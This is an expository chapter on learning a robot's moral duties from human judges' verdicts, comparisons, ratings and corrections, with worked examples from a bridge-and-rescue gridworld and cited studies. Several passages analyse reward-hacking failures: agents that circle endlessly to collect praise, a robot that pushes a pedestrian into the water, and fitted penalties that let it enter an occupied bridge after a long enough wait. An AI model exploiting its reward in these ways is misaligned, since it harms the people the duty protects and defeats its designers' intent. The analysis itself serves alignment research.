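A judge might watch recordings of three runs. In run A the robot knocks a man off the bridge and drives on. In run B it knocks him off and then pulls him out. In run C it waits until he has crossed.

A verdict on each run (breach, breach, no breach) shows which runs breach the duty, but it treats A and B alike, so a robot that has already pushed someone would learn nothing about the value of going back for him. Ratings can put B above A, but judges may use the scale differently, with one giving a 7 where another gives a 5.

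Comparisons avoid this, since the judge only has to say which of two runs is better, and a statistical model turns many such choices into scores. Here they would rank C above B and B above A. But a judge could give the same order whether they thought all three runs were acceptable or all three were breaches, so comparisons alone cannot show which runs fulfil the duty. The designer can fix this by also asking for a verdict on some of the runs. Comparisons also force judges to choose between two runs when the duty allows either. If the robot helped Ana with her bags in one run and Ben in another, a judge who has to prefer one will pick it for a reason unrelated to the duty, so the answers should include "equally good".

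A correction that includes a reason helps a program build rules that carry over to new situations. But as the bridge world showed, the correction helps little if it only names a duty the agent already knows. A correction about how to fulfil a duty must also say what to do, as in "Go to the woman by the pier first, because she has been in the water longest."

The judge can also demonstrate by controlling the robot, which conveys details that are hard to put into words, such as how far behind a pedestrian to stay. But a demonstration shows only one acceptable way of behaving and leaves the learner to guess which details matter. Demonstrations also teach prohibitions poorly, because the robot may see a hundred runs without a push and still not know whether pushing is forbidden or was just never needed. People's decisions also differ from their judgements. Malle's review cites several studies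 in which people answered differently when asked what they would do and what someone should do. If a kind demonstrator helps both Ana and Ben, it will look as if the duty requires helping both, even if it doesn't.

### What the judges know

In Dargasz's experiments, the judge taught the agent to put rescue first when one person was drowning and another was blocking the bridge. Dargasz considers this ranking sound, assuming the judge did not know how long a person could survive in the water or how likely a collision was to push someone in.

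The ranking looks worse once the timing is known. In the original version of the world, the agent could have waited one step for the bridge to clear and still reached the drowning person in time. A second agent, which Dargasz trained on a single combined reward, learned to do this. A judge who knew the timing would presumably have called the push a breach.

Dargasz then added chance to the simulation. A collision pushed the person off the bridge half the time, and a person in the water had a fixed chance of drowning at each step. The agent started every run facing the dilemma and always went to the rescue. With a 0.1 chance of drowning per step, it saved the drowning person in 761 of 1,000 runs and pushed the person on the bridge into the water in 456. Raising the chance to 0.11 made little difference. At 0.3, the setting used in the runs described earlier, it saved the drowning person in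 only 413 runs and pushed the other person in 450. Dargasz expects people to object more strongly to the ranking when they see such results.

A rough calculation suggests instead that the case for rushing is stronger when the chance of drowning at each step is 0.3 than when it is 0.1, although the agent saves fewer people at 0.3. If waiting one step is enough to clear the bridge, as in the original version, it exposes the person in the water to one more chance of drowning. At 0.1, rescues therefore fall from 761 to about 685, so the agent loses 76 rescues and avoids 456 pushes, or six pushes for each lost rescue. At 0.3, rescues fall from 413 to about 289, so it loses 124 and avoids 450 pushes, or fewer than four for each lost rescue. The calculation assumes that everybody the agent pushes gets out safely. If some of them drown, the case for waiting is stronger. A judge who sees only the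 totals, or only a single run, cannot work this out.

Dargasz nevertheless sees an advantage in hiding such numbers from the judge. The odds in a simulation may be an accident of that simulation, and a judge who could infer them from the results might teach a ranking that is wrong elsewhere. If the odds come from real statistics, or if a swimmer's frantic movements show that little time is left, Dargasz thinks the judge probably should take them into account. It is an open question how much the odds must change to reverse the ranking, although a move from 0.1 to 0.11 is surely too small.

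A workable rule is to tell the judges what the robot will be able to observe or estimate when it acts, and little else. If they can see a countdown to drowning and the robot cannot, they will give opposite verdicts on situations that look identical to the robot, and the learned reward can only settle on a value between the two. For the same reason, the designer might stop the recording at the moment of choice, before the judges see whether anyone fell in.

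### How steady the judges are

A judge who sees the same case twice may answer differently. The most detailed measurements of this come from decisions about kidney transplants, where people chose between two patients rather than judging whether anyone had fulfilled a duty.

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, showed people pairs of fictional patients and asked who should get the only available kidney. The patients differed in features such as the years of life they would gain and the number of people who depended on them. Each session had 60 pairs, and people took part in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs appeared in every session, with the features reordered and the patients often swapped between sides of the screen to make the pairs harder to recognise. The team ran two studies with 112 recruits in total, and analysed the 71 who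 answered at least half of the questions.

Three of the repeated pairs were easy, and people gave their usual answer to them about 99 per cent of the time. On controversial pairs, Boerstler and colleagues report that people departed from their usual answer in around 10 to 18 per cent of their answers on average. In the larger study, they did so in between 12 and 14 per cent of answers to each of the three controversial pairs. Some individuals never changed their answer on the controversial pairs, while others were no more consistent than a coin toss. Only 5 of the 52 people in the larger study gave the same answer every time on all six repeated pairs.

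Carelessness does not seem to be the main cause of people's inconsistent answers. In the larger study, people took longer over answers that broke with their usual choice. On one pair of patients, these answers took an average of 13.7 seconds, against 9.1 for the usual choice. People also changed their answers more often when their other answers implied that the two patients had nearly equal priority. The inconsistency is mostly in close cases, which are also where a designer most needs a judge.

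*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) repeated the exercise with more people and eight features per patient. Of the 1,227 people who passed the attention checks, 404 completed at least three of the five sessions, and the results cover only them. On average, they departed from their usual answers about 6 to 20 per cent of the time, and more often when a pair gave them more to weigh up. People who drop out of a long survey may well answer less consistently than those who finish it, so the rates for a general panel could be higher.

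Both teams' measure of steadiness also makes people look steadier than they are. They counted whichever answer a person gave more often as the usual one, so nobody could score below 50 per cent. Someone who tossed a coin for each of ten answers would score about 62 per cent on average.

Keswani and colleagues then trained models to predict people's answers. They compared steady people with those who both wavered on the repeated pairs and seemed to change their priorities between sessions. The error rate was higher for the unsteady group, by 0.16 with one type of model and 0.05 with another. Some of this error is unavoidable, because no model can predict a random answer. But the unsteady group's errors also tended to increase with time since the training answers, which suggests that some of these people were changing their views.

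Other people came to rely more heavily on the feature they cared about most. They may have worked out what mattered to them, or they may have been getting tired. A designer should follow a real change of mind and ignore the effects of fatigue, but Keswani and colleagues concede that choices alone do not show which one caused the shift, so they recommend collecting people's reasons too.

Verdicts on duties may be more or less stable than choices between patients. Someone who is nearly indifferent between two patients still has to pick one, whereas a judge of the robot can call both runs acceptable. The closest evidence is an earlier study, which Boerstler and colleagues cite, of dilemmas in which an agent could sacrifice some people to save others. Between 8 and 20 per cent of its participants changed their answer on whether the agent should do so.

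### How many answers to collect

Suppose a judge gives their usual answer to a difficult case 85 per cent of the time, which is close to the figures for the controversial kidney pairs, and suppose each answer is independent of the others. If the designer asks twice, the answers match when both are the usual one or both are the unusual one:

0.85² + 0.15² = 0.745

So the judge contradicts themselves about a quarter of the time. If the designer asks three times and takes the majority, the result is the usual answer with probability

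0.85³ + 3 × 0.85² × 0.15 ≈ 0.94

Five answers raise this to about 0.97.

Real judges will gain less than this, because some are much steadier than others. If half of them never waver and the other half give their usual answer only 70 per cent of the time, the average is still 85 per cent. For the waverers, though, the majority of three answers matches the usual one only 78 per cent of the time, which brings the overall figure to 89 per cent. Answers are also not independent if the judge remembers the last one or is in the same mood, so it is better to ask on different days. A judge who is evenly torn has no usual answer, however many times they are asked. Asking repeatedly still shows the designer that the case is a toss-up for that judge, so the designer can avoid attaching a large penalty to either action.

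Repeating questions also means asking about fewer situations. With 300 answers from a judge, the designer can cover 300 situations once or 100 situations three times. Repeating easy cases is a waste if people answer them the same way 99 per cent of the time. It makes more sense to ask about most situations once, since fitting a reward averages out some of the errors across similar situations. The designer can then save the repeats for close calls and for the cases later used to test the agent.

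Taking the majority of one person's answers can also record a view that the person has given up. If a judge says twice that following a pedestrian is acceptable, then thinks about it and decides that it is not, the majority answer is still "acceptable". Asking judges for a reason whenever an answer changes would catch at least some of these cases.

### When the judges disagree

If two judges have exactly the same views but each gives their usual answer 85 per cent of the time on difficult cases, they will disagree on about a quarter of those cases. The designer therefore needs to know how often the judges contradict themselves before treating a split between them as a moral disagreement.

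A split between judges can be misleading, as the kidney data show. Boerstler and colleagues fitted models to people's answers and checked how often two models would choose the same patient. In their larger study, models of different people agreed on about 73 per cent of possible pairs of patients, while models of the same person, fitted to different sessions, agreed on only about 80 per cent. Some of that shortfall comes from the fitting, because models of an artificial judge that applied a fixed list of rules without error agreed on only about 89 per cent across sessions.

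Some disagreement will be real, and the designer must decide how to handle it. Averaging is simple, but it lets a few extreme answers determine the result. If the robot can again save two people by pushing one, and each rescue is worth 1, it gains by pushing as long as the penalty is less than 2. If seven judges want a penalty of 1 and three want a penalty of 10, the average is 3.7 and the robot does not push, even though seven of the ten judges chose a penalty that would have allowed it. Perhaps strong convictions should count for more, but averaging also gives judges a reason to exaggerate, since a judge who says 20 instead of 10 raises the average more.

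A majority vote gives judges no reason to exaggerate, and in this example it would have the robot push. But it ignores how strongly the minority objects. If the minority are the people who use the bridge, they may be outvoted every time.

Majorities can also be inconsistent. Suppose three judges agree that the robot failed in its duty if a person was in danger and the robot could have reached them in time. Cora thinks both conditions were met, so she finds a breach. Dev thinks the person was in danger but out of reach, and Eli thinks the robot could have got there but the person was only swimming, so neither finds a breach. A majority accepts each condition, but a majority also finds no breach. The robot will therefore learn that it fulfilled its duty if the designer collects the judges' verdicts, but that it failed if the designer has them vote on each condition.

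With three or more options, majority preferences can form a cycle. Suppose Cora prefers rushing across the bridge, then waiting, then a detour; Dev prefers waiting, then the detour, then rushing; and Eli prefers the detour, then rushing, then waiting. Two of the three prefer rushing to waiting, two prefer waiting to the detour, and two prefer the detour to rushing. No reward function can reproduce these preferences, because it would have to score rushing higher than waiting, waiting higher than the detour, and the detour higher than rushing.

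The designer can also fit a separate model to each judge and combine the models only when training the robot. This keeps minority views visible and lets the designer try a different voting rule without collecting new answers, but it needs many more answers from each judge. Keswani and colleagues had at least 180 from each person, and their individual models predicted each person's answers better than a language model trained on everyone's answers together. The two approaches also used different types of model, so pooling may not be the only reason for the gap.

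The designer still has to choose a rule for combining the models. Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, argue that designers should base this choice on social choice theory, which studies how to turn many people's preferences into one decision. They also want the theory to guide the choice of people and the type of feedback. Its main attraction is that the designer must state requirements in advance, for example that all judges count equally or that an option everyone prefers should win, and can then check which rules meet them. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) surveys this research, including proofs that existing alignment methods violate such requirements under certain conditions.

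Social choice theory is not enough to make the choice. Arrow's theorem, its best-known result, shows that with three or more options, no rule for combining rankings can satisfy even a short list of reasonable requirements. Duties raise a further difficulty because the theory mostly deals with what people want, while a verdict that the robot breached its duty is a claim about what it owed somebody, and a majority can be wrong about that.

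For prohibitions, a designer might forbid any action that, say, a fifth of the judges call a breach, instead of requiring a majority. If the robot wrongly goes ahead at the bridge, somebody ends up in the river, which is worse than the late parcel that results from wrongly waiting. This rule fails when a rescue conflicts with the prohibition, because a fifth of the judges may object to each action the robot could take, including waiting.

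## Fitting a reward function to ratings and comparisons

Once the judges have answered, a program fits a reward function to their answers by searching for the one that best predicts them. This replaces the trial and error of designers who have no judges, who mostly pick the reward values themselves and adjust them until the agent behaves as intended. Rigley, Chapman and colleagues (2025), in *ME*, cite earlier work on self-driving cars in which the penalty for a collision ranged from −10 to −1,000. They also cite an experiment in which experts needed four attempts on average to write a working reward function for a four-by-four grid.

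### From answers to numbers

The program starts from a set of recorded runs, or short clips of them, and the judges' answers about each. The designer first decides what the reward can depend on. The simplest choice is a few features, such as how many steps the robot spent waiting and how often it entered an occupied bridge. The return of a run is a weighted sum of its features, and fitting means finding the weights. The alternative is a neural network that takes the whole map and the robot's action as input and outputs a reward for each step. A network can pick up details the designer didn't think to list, such as how close the robot came to a pedestrian, but it needs many more answers and is much harder to interpret than a short list of weights.

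Fitting to comparisons requires a formula that links returns to choices. The common one is the Bradley-Terry model, which can also rate chess players from the results of their games. If G(A) and G(B) are the returns of two runs, the model gives the probability that a judge prefers run A as

P(A preferred to B) = exp G(A) / (exp G(A) + exp G(B))

The model's prediction depends only on the difference between the two runs' returns. If the returns are equal, it predicts an even split. A difference of 1 gives the better run 73 per cent of the choices, a difference of 2 gives 88 per cent, and a difference of 3 gives 95 per cent. The model assumes that judges try to pick the better run but sometimes make mistakes, mostly when the runs are close. That fits the kidney studies, where people wavered mainly on close cases.

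The program starts with arbitrary weights and uses them to calculate the probability of each choice the judges made. It then adjusts the weights to raise those probabilities. If the judge picked run A and the current weights gave A a 60 per cent chance of being picked, the program raises the weights on whatever A had more of. If they already gave A a 95 per cent chance, it hardly changes them. After many passes, the weights settle. An answer of "equally good" can count as half a vote for each run.

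Ordinary regression is enough for ratings. The program adjusts the weights until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the judges' scores, usually by minimising the sum of squared differences. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) classes both ratings and comparisons as evaluative because they assess conduct but, unlike corrections, do not show the agent how to improve it.

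One round of judging and fitting is seldom enough. The first runs come from an untrained robot that moves aimlessly around the map. After training on the fitted reward, the robot does things that none of those runs contained, and the reward for them is little more than a guess. The designer therefore asks the judges about the new behaviour, refits the reward to all the answers, and resumes training. Christiano and colleagues brought this method to deep reinforcement learning in 2017, using people's choices between short clips.

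### How a prohibition becomes a price

This example uses invented numbers to show how fitting the reward can affect a duty. Suppose there is no discounting and the reward has only two weights, one for each step of delay and one for entering an occupied bridge.

The judges first compare two runs that differ only in that one robot arrives five steps late. Of their answers, 73 per cent favour the prompt robot. In the Bradley-Terry model, the difference between two returns is the natural logarithm of the odds:

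ln(0.73 / 0.27) ≈ 1.0

Five steps of delay cost 1.0, so each step costs 0.2. Next, the judges compare a robot that waits three steps for a pedestrian to cross with one that enters the bridge at once, and 80 per cent prefer the one that waits:

ln(0.80 / 0.20) ≈ 1.4

The wait costs 3 × 0.2 = 0.6, and entering must be worse than that by 1.4, so entering costs about 2.0.

These weights reproduce both answers. But with a penalty of 0.2 for each step of waiting and 2.0 for entering, a robot trained on them will wait at most 10 steps. If a pedestrian stops on the bridge and the robot expects to wait eleven steps, it enters. The judges may well have believed that the robot must never enter an occupied bridge, but neither question let them say so, and the fit gave entering only a finite penalty.

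The fitted reward gives a twelve-step wait a penalty of 2.4 and entering a penalty of 2.0, so it predicts that only 40 per cent of judges will prefer to wait. If judges are asked and 80 per cent still prefer to wait, the length of the delay evidently makes little difference to them.

Adding this answer to the data does not fix the reward function. If the designer asks all three questions equally often and refits the same two weights, the penalty is about 0.09 for each step and about 2.1 for entering. The robot now enters after about 23 steps instead of ten. The new weights also fit the answers poorly. They predict that 61 per cent of people will favour the prompt robot in the first question, but 73 per cent did. A long enough delay still outweighs any finite penalty for entering, so further answers can only change how long that delay must be.

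The size of the penalty also depends on how often the judges slip or disagree, which is not the same as how seriously they take the duty. If every judge prefers the three-step wait, the odds are infinite, and so is the best-fitting penalty for entering. Programs usually avoid this by discouraging large weights, so the penalty then depends partly on how strongly they are set to do so. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows that judges who never slipped would reveal only the order of the runs. Judges who slip also reveal the size of the differences, but only if their mistakes follow the pattern that the formula assumes. They may not, since an 80 per cent majority could also come from four judges who are certain and a fifth who is equally certain of the opposite.

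The designer can find out what sort of duty the judges have in mind by choosing comparisons near the suspected limit, with waits of, say, 8, 10, 12, 20 and 100 steps. If the share who prefer waiting drops below half at some length of wait, most judges accept entering at that point, and the reward should start to favour entering there too. If the share stays at 80 per cent even for 100 steps, the judges are treating the duty as a prohibition.

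A prohibition belongs outside the weighted sum. The designer can set a limit of zero on entries, as with pushes earlier, and use the comparisons only to rank runs that respect it. Alternatively, the designer can ask the judges which runs are breaches, find the score below which most runs are breaches, and forbid the robot from choosing conduct that scores lower, however much task reward it would earn. Comparisons cannot supply this threshold, so it has to come from the judges' verdicts. The score must also measure the duty alone, because if delay lowered it too, a very long wait would fall below the threshold.

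### Ratings as the reward

Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, used people's moral ratings directly as a reward. They wrote 50 short descriptions of actions, such as stealing a quarter from a shopkeeper or refusing to pay for a taxi ride. Twenty people rated how ethical the actions were, from 0 (very bad) to 100 (very good), and each action's average rating became its score.

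The agent's task was a bandit problem, a series of choices in which no choice affects the next. At each of 1,000 steps, it picked one of ten actions on offer and received that action's score with a little random noise. Only 25 of the 50 actions were available during this phase. Afterwards the agent had to choose among the other 25 without further learning, so it could only guess their scores from their similarity to actions it had tried.

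Wynn and colleagues varied the source of these similarities. When other people had judged how alike the actions were, the agent earned an average of 80 per step while learning and chose an action rated below 50 about 38 times in 1,000. On the unfamiliar actions it averaged 71 and made about 18 such choices. As a control, they based the similarities only on the number of characters in each description. The agent then averaged 44 and made 594 low-rated choices while learning, and averaged 52 and made 438 on the unfamiliar actions.

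Wynn and colleagues also took similarities from 20 language models. Agents tended to have a higher average score on unfamiliar actions when these similarities were closer to people's own, with a rank correlation of 0.63. During learning, the agents with more human-like similarities made slightly more bad choices, but these were mostly actions rated just under 50, and the agents chose far fewer of the really bad ones.

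The ratings of the actions were the same throughout, so the differences came entirely from how the agent generalised. The features in the bridge world matter for the same reason. If they record the robot's position but not how close it is to other people, the reward function cannot learn that the judges object to closeness.

The experiment has a weakness as a model for learning duties, because it asked raters how virtuous an action was rather than whether it fulfilled a duty. The actions included paying for a nice cup of coffee, which almost no one has a duty to do. An agent that maximises such ratings seeks the most admirable action available, whereas a duty only requires it to meet a minimum standard. The list also included a lifeguard who rescues a girl only because she was flirting with him. Raters who disapprove of his motive will presumably give the rescue a lower rating, and a reward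 function based only on conduct would then discourage rescuing her. Wynn and colleagues caution that their raters were English-speaking internet users in the United States and that nobody should use the scores to certify a system as moral.

The bandit setting also hides a problem with the scale. When each choice is independent, adding 50 to all the scores doesn't change which choice is best. But a robot in the bridge world collects a score at every step. If an ordinary step scores 60 out of 100, the robot may get the highest total by never delivering the package, because delivery ends the run and it stops collecting scores.

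Subtracting 100 from every rating removes this incentive but creates another. An ordinary step now earns −40, and a step onto an occupied bridge, if judges rate it 10, earns −90. The robot therefore gains by stepping onto an occupied bridge whenever that saves it three ordinary steps, which would earn −120 in total. For a duty reward, the natural zero is the line between fulfilment and breach, so that acceptable conduct earns nothing and only a breach is penalised. Judges have to say where that line falls on the scale, since 50 out of 100 need not mean "just acceptable" to them.

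### Values from scientific models

Rigley and colleagues had the same difficulty with the scale, and shifted their values below zero so that the agent would not circle around high-scoring squares. They derived their values from scientific models of the agent's field, without any human judgements of its conduct, and describe this as cutting out "the error-prone middle human".

They tested the idea on simulated drones in grids of twenty squares by twenty. One drone dropped aid in a disaster area, another crossed a game reserve, and a third carried a defibrillator to somebody in cardiac arrest. For the third, the value of a square depended on the patient's expected chance of survival if the defibrillator arrived after t minutes:

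chance of survival = 0.549 × t^(−0.584)

By this formula, the chance falls from 55 to 37 per cent between one minute and two, but only from 21 to 19 per cent between five minutes and six. A fixed penalty for each step of delay does not reflect this difference.

For each kind of mission, Rigley and colleagues built five maps and compared the modelled reward with five hand-set ones. In the disaster area, the modelled reward led to routes that relieved more total damage than the hand-set average on four of the five maps, although the best hand-set reward sometimes did better. In the game reserve, the drone with the modelled reward disturbed no wildlife on any map, while the hand-set rewards often led to disturbance. In the defibrillator missions, the modelled reward only equalled the best hand-set one, a simple penalty of 1 per step. A single programmer wrote all the hand-set rewards, and the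 scores came largely from the same models that supplied the modelled rewards, which probably biased the scores in favour of the modelled rewards.

For the duty to rescue, a model like this could supply facts that judges lack, such as how quickly a swimmer's chances fall in cold water, but not the moral weights. In the disaster mission, Rigley and colleagues multiplied the predicted deaths, the number of people affected and the financial damage, and assumed that all three were equally important, which many people would reject. Rigley and colleagues acknowledge that the moral principles still come from people, and they also manually set the reward for reaching the destination to 50. A designer could take the survival curve from a model and ask judges how much risk to a pedestrian a faster rescue would justify.

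### Praise and blame as messages

People who teach a robot by praising or scolding it as it works do not give rewards in the technical sense of amounts for the learner to maximise. Adding up their feedback to get the robot's reward would be easier, but it would treat the feedback as such an amount.

In *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015) asked 39 people to train virtual dogs to reach a house by following a path around a garden. After each move, the trainer chose a response on a scale from a mild electric shock (−1) to a few treats (+1). The researchers then added up the responses for a loop of six moves that brought the dog back to where it had started. The total averaged +1.20 and was positive for 36 of the 39 trainers, so a dog that maximised this reward would keep walking in circles and never enter the house.

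The trainers were telling the dog which moves were right. Seventeen rewarded correct moves and punished incorrect ones. Another 17 rewarded the dog for staying on the path even when it walked away from the house, so it could have collected treats by looping back and forth. Only one trainer's feedback suited a dog that maximises reward. In a second experiment, 37 people trained a single dog over eight simulated days. They gave smaller rewards as it improved, but 24 of them still gave the loop a positive total at the end. *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) reported three sets of experiments, including one in which people taught real learning algorithms. People showed the same strong tendency to use feedback as a signal.

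A robot that maximises the sum of such signals could easily go wrong at the bridge. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a bystander gives the robot 1 whenever it steps back to let somebody pass and −0.5 whenever it steps up to an occupied bridge. With γ at 0.9, each round of stepping up and back is worth −0.5 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.4. If the bridge stays busy, repeating this endlessly is worth 0.4 / (1 − 0.81), or about 2.1. Delivering the package earns at most 1, so the robot steps up and back for ever instead of delivering it.

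Feedback also depends on what people expect of the learner. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, had people train a virtual dog that behaved badly, passably or well in its first two attempts. In the third attempt, every dog took the passable route, which avoided the forbidden squares but was longer than necessary. On a scale from −50 to 50, people gave the first step of that route an average of 9.8 if the dog had behaved badly before, −18.3 if it had behaved passably, and −10.8 if it had behaved well. A Markov reward assigns this step the same number regardless of the dog's earlier behaviour. A regression on three groups of equal size would put that number at about −6, which matches none of the three averages.

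The same mismatch can make a robot unlearn what it has just learned. MacGlashan and colleagues tested TAMER, an older method that treats each piece of feedback as a sample of the reward. They used a rapid burst of rewards to teach a small robot to stay still when it saw a ball, and then taught it to move forward when it saw a cylinder. When shown both objects, the robot correctly stayed still. The trainer rewarded it once for this, and it then moved forward. The single reward was much smaller than the burst it had learned to predict, so its estimate of the reward for staying still fell below its estimate for moving.

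Their own method, COACH, treats feedback as a comment on how an action compares with the agent's usual conduct. In symbols, this is the advantage

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

where Q is the return the agent can expect if it takes action a and then follows its current policy, and V is the return it can expect if it follows that policy from the start. As a good action becomes habitual, its advantage shrinks to zero, much as trainers' praise fades. With COACH, the robot learned five behaviours in under two minutes each, although the only trainer was a member of the research team.

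Rating a robot against its own past behaviour suits teaching skills better than judging duties. A trainer who rates this way might praise the robot for pushing one person a day off a bridge when it used to push five, but the person it pushes is entitled to have it judged by a fixed standard. Designers can get closer to a fixed standard by asking people to judge recordings without telling them how the robot used to behave, and by mixing old and new runs in each batch when refitting the reward.

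A cleverer learner might be able to work out what people mean by their feedback, as people do. In *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference* (2021), Sarin, Ho and colleagues found that people expect a harmless punishment with a clear message to work as well as a harmful one. But in *What people learn from punishment* (2025), Radkani, Tenenbaum and Saxe measured what onlookers learn from watching one person punish another, and their model explains how reasonable people can come away with opposite interpretations. A robot that interprets a scolding as a message needs assumptions about the person scolding it, and these could be wrong too.

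### Different rewards that fit the same answers

Even careful verdicts on recordings may not settle which reward is right. Suppose that in every judged run, the pedestrian on the bridge is within two squares of the robot when the robot enters. A reward that penalises entering an occupied bridge then fits the answers as well as one that penalises coming within two squares of a person. On a long bridge with somebody at the far end, the first reward makes the robot wait and the second lets it follow at a distance, which is the choice Dargasz's judge and agent disagreed about. Asking about a single clip of a long bridge might therefore help identify the right reward, while more answers about the same kind of run would not.

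Some of this ambiguity is harmless. Suppose the designer gives every situation s a number Φ(s) and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each move from s to s′. The robot might then gain reward when it reaches the southern shore and lose it when it goes back. With discounting included, these amounts cancel around any loop, so the best policy stays the same. Skalse and colleagues prove that comparisons of whole runs cannot reveal the addition if every starting situation has the same Φ. Two fitted rewards can therefore look very different and still lead to the same conduct. The trainers' treats for the virtual dog did not cancel, so circling was worthwhile.

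Other ambiguities matter once the robot moves to a new place. Suppose a collision on the bridge knocks the other person into the water half the time. One reward function subtracts 2 for every collision, while another subtracts 4 if the person falls and nothing otherwise. Both subtract 2 per collision on average, so a robot or human demonstrator seeking the best average return on this bridge would behave the same way under either. No number of demonstrations there could tell the two apart. On a bridge with railings, where nobody can fall, only the first still discourages collisions.

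Some learning data, such as demonstrations, leave open how a reward is divided among the possible outcomes of an action. Skalse and colleagues prove that, when rewards can depend on the outcome, a reward function can fit such data perfectly and still give any average value to an action whose outcomes have different probabilities in the new world.

In principle, comparisons of clips do much better. If the judges see whether the person falls, they will treat the two kinds of collision alike under the first reward and differently under the second. If the judges gave unlimited answers and their mistakes followed the assumed pattern, comparisons of clips of every length would determine the reward for everything that can happen in that world. But real data are finite, and Skalse and colleagues concede that people rarely fit such assumptions perfectly.

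This conflicts with the advice to stop the recording before the judges see whether anyone fell, which keeps bad luck from affecting their verdicts. A designer who follows that advice can let the reward depend only on the situation and the action, so that the fall has no penalty of its own. The collision then gets the same penalty on a bridge with railings as on one without, whether or not the judges would agree. Skalse and colleagues suggest combining data from several environments to reduce the ambiguity. Here that means showing the judges both kinds of bridge and asking about the collision on each.

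## Learning rules and limits from judged cases and from conduct

A fitted reward gives conduct a score that can be weighed against other rewards, even when the judges had a rule in mind, such as never entering an occupied bridge. The designer can instead try to recover the rule and build a shield, a cost function or a reward function from it. Judges may state part of the rule when they correct the agent. Otherwise a program has to infer it from verdicts on cases or from how people behave.

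### Rules from a judge's corrections

Baum and colleagues give their agent a set of rules, some ranked above others. Each rule links a fact to a duty, as in "if a person is in the water, rescue them". They use the philosopher John Horty's logic, in which each rule is a default that holds unless a conflicting rule of higher rank also applies.

The agent starts with no rules at all, and at every step it goes through the same cycle:

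1. It lists the morally relevant facts around it and the rules that these facts trigger.
2. It checks whether any single action could be the first step towards fulfilling all the resulting duties. If none could, the rules conflict.
3. It settles the conflict by the ranking. If the ranking is silent, it picks one consistent set of duties at random.
4. It chooses an action from those that fit the duties it has settled on.
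5. If the action breached a duty, the judge names the duty and the fact behind it. The agent adds this rule if it is new, and ranks it above the rules it has just acted on.

Suppose the agent already has a rule to rescue people in the water and a rule to wait while someone is on the bridge, but no ranking between them. One person is drowning to the south, and another is standing on the bridge in between. A rescue has to begin with a step south, which the duty to wait forbids, so the agent picks one of the two duties at random, say waiting. It may then take any action except going south, and it stays where it is. The judge replies that it should have rescued the person because the person was drowning. The agent already has that rule, so it changes only the ranking, and next time it goes south.

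The new ranking matters only when the duties conflict. If the person is drowning near the northern shore, the agent can rescue them without crossing the bridge, so both duties bind. The agent also learns a ranking only from its mistakes. If it had picked the rescue by luck, the judge would have said nothing, and the agent would have picked at random again next time.

The judge corrected the agent by naming a duty, "rescue", rather than a movement such as "go south". The correction taught the agent which duty binds, but the agent could act on it only because it already had a list of the movements that begin a rescue. The judge's reactions contain some information about those movements. Whenever the agent acts under a duty to rescue, an objection marks the action as unacceptable and silence marks it as acceptable. A designer could record these labels and train a classifier on them, but the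 algorithm does not use them.

Its way of updating the ranking also causes problems once there are more duties. The published version places the corrected duty above every rule the agent was acting on, even if they didn't conflict. Suppose the robot is waiting at the bridge for a pedestrian and fails to hold a gate for a man with a pram, though it could easily have done both. The correction adds a gate rule and ranks it above the bridge rule. If the two ever conflict, the robot will walk onto an occupied bridge to hold a gate. A second correction doesn't fix this, because the algorithm adds rankings and never removes them. Each rule would then outrank the other, and neither could bind. The designer could avoid the original mistake by changing the ranking only when no action would have served both duties, which the agent can already check.

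Judges who contradict each other, or themselves, produce the same deadlock. Baum and colleagues recognise that human feedback may be inconsistent but leave the problem for later, though it would come up quickly. Suppose a judge gives their usual answer to a hard case 85 per cent of the time, and the robot has learned that answer. The chance of at least one contrary correction in the next ten such cases is then 1 − 0.85¹⁰, or about 80 per cent. A simple safeguard would be to count the corrections on each side and follow the majority.

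### When one duty outweighs another

A fixed ranking of duties puts the rescue first even when the danger in the water is slight. In *GenEth*, Anderson and Anderson (2014) describe a program that uses ethicists' verdicts to learn when one duty outweighs another. It represents each action as a list of whole numbers, one per duty. A positive number measures how far the action satisfies the duty, and a negative number measures how far the action violates it.

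One of their examples is a car that can take over from its driver. In one case, a bale of hay lies in the lane ahead and the driver starts to brake. The car can't change lanes, and another vehicle is so close behind that it will hit the car if the driver brakes hard. The ethicists' verdict is that the car should take control. The program works with the differences between the two options:

| Duty | Take control | Leave it to the driver | Difference |
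|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent collisions | −1 | −2 | 1 |
| Stay in lane | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Respect the driver's autonomy | −1 | 1 | −2 |
| Keep to the speed limit | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Prevent imminent harm to people | 2 | −2 | 4 |

Taking control is worse for the driver's autonomy by 2, but better at preventing collisions by 1 and harm by 4. Reversing the signs (−1, 0, 2, 0, −4) gives an example of a wrong preference.

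The program looks for a principle that accepts every right preference and rejects every wrong one. It begins with a principle that accepts everything, in the form of a minimum for each difference, with all the minimums set as low as possible. It then raises the minimums until the principle rejects the wrong preferences. If this also shuts out a right one, the program adds an alternative clause to let that one back in. From six driving cases, it arrived at a principle with five clauses. One action is preferable to another if at least one of these is true:

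- it is better at staying in lane by at least 1
- it is better at preventing collisions by at least 1
- it is better at preventing harm by at least 1
- it is better at keeping to the speed limit by at least 1, and worse at preventing harm by no more than 1
- it is worse by no more than 1 on each of four duties: staying in lane, autonomy, the speed limit and preventing harm

This principle gives the right answer in all six cases, but it contradicts itself in an obvious seventh, where the car has to leave its lane to avoid a pedestrian. Leaving the lane is preferable under the third clause because it better prevents harm, but staying is preferable under the first because it keeps the car in its lane. Anderson and Anderson say that six cases can't cover everything a driving system needs and that more cases would refine the result. Adding the pedestrian case would do so, because the program would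 then have to attach a condition about harm to the first clause.

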